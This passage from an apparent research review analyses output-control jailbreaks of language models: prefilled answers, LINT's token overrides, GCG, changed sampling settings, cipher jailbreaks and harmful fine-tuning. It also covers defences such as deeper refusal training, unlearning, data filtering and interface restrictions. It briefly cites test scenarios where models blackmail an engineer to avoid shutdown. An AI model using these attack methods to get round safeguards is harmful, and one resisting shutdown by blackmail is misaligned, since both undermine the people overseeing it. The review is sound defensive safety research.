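Even with text-only access, the line is less sharp than Shen and colleagues suggest, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a harmful answer has probability *p* on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance is about 10% after 1,000 tries and 63% after 10,000. RIPPLE's first step obtains its targets this way, from plain requests. A model could meet Shen and colleagues' standard only if its harmful answers were too unlikely to appear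 in any realistic number of tries, so the probabilities matter under their definition too.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use LINT during training to measure a model's resistance to interrogation, on the theory that a model that withstands it is less likely to be jailbroken by prompts. The existing results can't confirm this, because none of the general-purpose open-weight models withstood LINT when it had access to enough of the token list. They do show that a model can fail under interrogation and still resist a particular prompt attack. Safety training made Llama 2 harder to jailbreak with GCG's prompts but barely protected it against someone who could choose its words. GCG did far worse on the smaller Llama 2 models than on Vicuna-7B, while LINT did about equally well on Llama 2 and Vicuna.

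## Later evidence on hidden knowledge and on remedies

LINT needed most of its overrides at the start of an answer, and RIPPLE met the strongest resistance at the first token. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation that fits both results. It calls safety alignment "shallow" if training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, enough to start a refusal, and leaves the later ones mostly unchanged.

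### How shallow is refusal?

Their simplest test used base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers began its answers with the first few words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can succeed on ordinary tests by only making those opening words more likely. The chat version of the same model began 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock phrases.

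To see how deep the change went, the researchers fed harmful answers to the chat and base models and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

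The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and a result of zero means the two models give identical probabilities. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

This is unsurprising given the usual training procedure. People who write example responses have no reason to write one that gives half the instructions and then refuses. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for responses it generated itself, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, hardly any harmful continuations remain to penalize.

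But refusal isn't entirely shallow. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose only to 57.0%. That is close to LINT's result on Llama 2 70B when it overrode only the start of the answer (26 of 50). Some of the remaining cases may have been poor answers instead of refusals, since even the base model gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the plain requests. The supplied text also came from a different model, a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it may have been harder for Llama 2 to continue. LINT's later overrides are better evidence that safety training had some effect deeper in the answer, because they raised its score from 26 to 47.

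### Training models to recover partway through

Qi and colleagues then tried to make the model refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They trained the chat model further on 256 artificial examples, many of which begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal. They mixed in harmless requests to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B chat | Success before | Success after |
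|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the sampling settings, on the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The cost was small. In a standard comparison of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against text-davinci-003 fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

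These attacks intervene only once, whereas LINT overrides the model each time it stops complying. Recovery training would probably make LINT override more often. To stop LINT altogether, the training would have to remove every useful continuation from the roughly 1,000 candidates that LINT examines at each refusal. It would have to do this throughout a 200-token answer, twice the length covered here.

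Recovery training also gives limited protection against someone who can retrain the model. Before this training, fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates to the weights. The recovery-trained model stayed safer when fine-tuned on harmless tasks, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

Later work has used other methods to extend refusals deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides the training into stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0 across three models between tokens 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that targeted extra training can restore deep refusals after task-specific fine-tuning has weakened them.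 Tao's later work with Yang addressed the same problem by copying back weights.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training should not aim for depth alone. A model that has started a harmful answer at any point tends to continue it, and training refusals to a greater depth only protects a longer stretch of the answer. Zhang and colleagues had relied on the same tendency, which is why LINT needed so few overrides. The 2026 paper proposes training the model against harmful text inserted at random points, so that it learns to stop wherever such text appears.

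A model may already have the information it needs to recognize that its own answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer, then examines the model's internal activity at that marker. The longer the answer, the easier it is to tell from this activity whether the answer is harmful. A provider could use this signal to stop a harmful answer at any length. LINT exploited a similar ability when it had models classify their own harmful text.

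### Are the extracted answers accurate?

Neither LINT's raters nor RIPPLE's judge checked whether answers were correct. Researchers can check correctness when they have planted the answer themselves. In an October 2025 experiment, researchers trained models to act on a fact, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. In every setting, supplying the start of the model's reply uncovered the fact more effectively than any other method tested, including those that read the model's internal activity. Controlling how a reply begins can therefore bring out something a model has really learned, although a planted secret is much simpler than a set of hazardous instructions.

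Published books are another good check, because no model could reproduce a whole novel by guessing. In January 2026, researchers reported that a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reproduced some books almost word for word, one with a recall score of 95.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 needed no jailbreak and scored 76.8% and 70.3% on the first Harry Potter book. GPT-4.1 scored 4.0%, but it refused to continue, so its low score is weak evidence of how much it had memorized. Popular novels are an easy case, since training data probably contains many copies and quotations. Much of the text LINT elicited was newly composed, so memorization tests are less relevant to it.

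The best evidence on questions that need more than recall comes from measurements of the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. Most of these measurements involve artificial refusals, but Nikolić and colleagues also tested the safety training that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had. They reworded school maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, which made the model refuse most of them. They compared its jailbroken answers with its answers to versions about unicorns and potions. Accuracy fell by up to 26%. In their other experiments, the loss was similar for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

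Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues found the opposite with newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The type of jailbreak probably explains much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 hide the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each jailbreak, which makes the loss look smaller.

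The loss was greater on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on one that mostly tested recall (12.0%). It also tended to rise with the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the question, with a rank correlation of 0.69. LINT adds no tokens, which is another reason to expect a low tax, though neither study tested this.

However, the Claude models would answer the benchmark questions without a jailbreak, so the experiment measures how much worse they answer when a question is disguised. It can't show whether safety training damaged the knowledge behind requests that the models normally refuse.

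### Removing the knowledge

Zhang and colleagues suggested two ways to protect models from interrogation. Developers could remove harmful knowledge through "machine unlearning", further training meant to make a model lose particular information, or obscure that knowledge so that harmful questions produce false answers.

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model, but it has mostly just hidden it. In the most informative test, researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and then ask about the others. The facts are independent, so the retraining can't teach the model the answers to the test questions, and if unlearning had erased the facts, the model could only guess. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites results by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88% of the knowledge came back after leading unlearning methods had been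 used.

Some unlearning methods fail even without retraining. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge with simple changes to the prompt. The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that a common family of methods, which reverses the usual training update on the unwanted text, often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. It also cites evidence that attacks that change the model's numerical inputs directly, instead of its words, can't reliably show whether unlearning worked. Such attacks have so much freedom that they might supply the missing content themselves. LINT is less open to this objection because it makes only a few choices per answer.

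Unlearning can also destroy harmless knowledge. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated questions designed to find such losses, which standard benchmarks had missed. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the questions, although the original model could answer them. Because the questions targeted failures, this figure doesn't measure the error rate in ordinary use.

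Unlearning methods that better withstand retraining may be possible. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* finds that existing methods mainly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal representations, and that retraining easily reverses these changes. The paper's method also changes weaker patterns, and the changes to those largely survive retraining.

A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to dual-use biology, research that could serve either medicine or weapons, and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents. The whole filtering process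 used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, because the attackers recovered little even though they could change the weights.

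Filtering has limits of its own:

- It comes too late for models that developers have already trained.
- O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their models reached 50% on a four-choice biology test, where guessing gives 25%, so the results may not hold for models that know much more.
- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, much as commercial chatbots restored the harmful text in RIPPLE's prompts. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.
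- It suits specialized facts better than general skills such as persuasion, which many of LINT's questions called for.

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from legitimate researchers. In 2026, Anthropic described a way to confine dual-use knowledge to separate modules inside a model, which a developer could switch on for approved users and off for everyone else.

### False answers and resistance scores

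There is less evidence for the proposal to induce false answers. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related technique, training on machine-written documents, and list it among their negative results. Even if inducing false answers worked, LINT's and RIPPLE's scoring would not show the benefit, because convincing but false instructions would count as a successful attack.

False answers would have one advantage over refusals. An attacker can easily recognize a refusal and override it, but a novice can't tell which of several fluent answers is correct, so the true answer could remain in the model and still be hard to pick out. But the model would also mislead people who ask for good reasons, and wrong instructions for a dangerous procedure could injure whoever follows them.

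The recovery training by Qi and colleagues gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' idea of using LINT to measure progress during training. The training that made Llama 2 resist supplied openings also cut GCG's success on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. The two forms of resistance improved together, though this evidence comes from one model and one kind of training.

The measure would become less useful if developers trained on it directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the assistant's reasons reduced it to about 3%. But training on near-copies of the test did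 not improve the models' results on separate audits, so the test had become a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked better. Three million tokens matched the test results of a dataset 28 times larger, and the model also did better on a separate assessment. These experiments concern a model's own conduct, and Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems such as a particular jailbreak. Still, a developer who wants to use LINT to find general weaknesses should keep it out of the training data.

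### What commercial interfaces still allow

A provider can block LINT by not letting users write any part of the model's answer. Anthropic used to let users write the beginning, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended doing so to control the answer's format. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept this, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for software for building AI agents. A user's post in a developer forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, quotes the resulting error message, which requires a conversation to end with the user's turn.

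Anthropic has restricted other controls too. Its *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any change to the main sampling settings. In Qi and colleagues' test, changing these settings was enough to jailbreak Llama 2 on more than half of the requests. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes limits on editing earlier parts of a conversation, which apply to every account on Claude Fable 5.2. Their stated purpose is to prevent distillation, the training of another model on Claude's output, so they don't show that Anthropic was responding to attacks like LINT. All of these rules are Anthropic's, and an attacker can look for a provider with looser ones.

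Classifiers add a layer that doesn't depend on the model's own refusals. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model runs with separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and the interface reports which policy area led to a refusal. Zhu and colleagues tested Anthropic's biology classifier with 25 harmful prompts on each of three earlier models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never got past it. But the strongest recent attack evaded it 92–100% of the time and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Classifiers for biology and cybersecurity would also miss many of LINT's questions, such as those asking for abusive messages.

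None of these restrictions can protect an open-weight model, because its users control the software around it. Only protections built into the weights remain, and users can try to train those away. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so restrictions on a commercial interface may keep a given capability from attackers for no longer than that.
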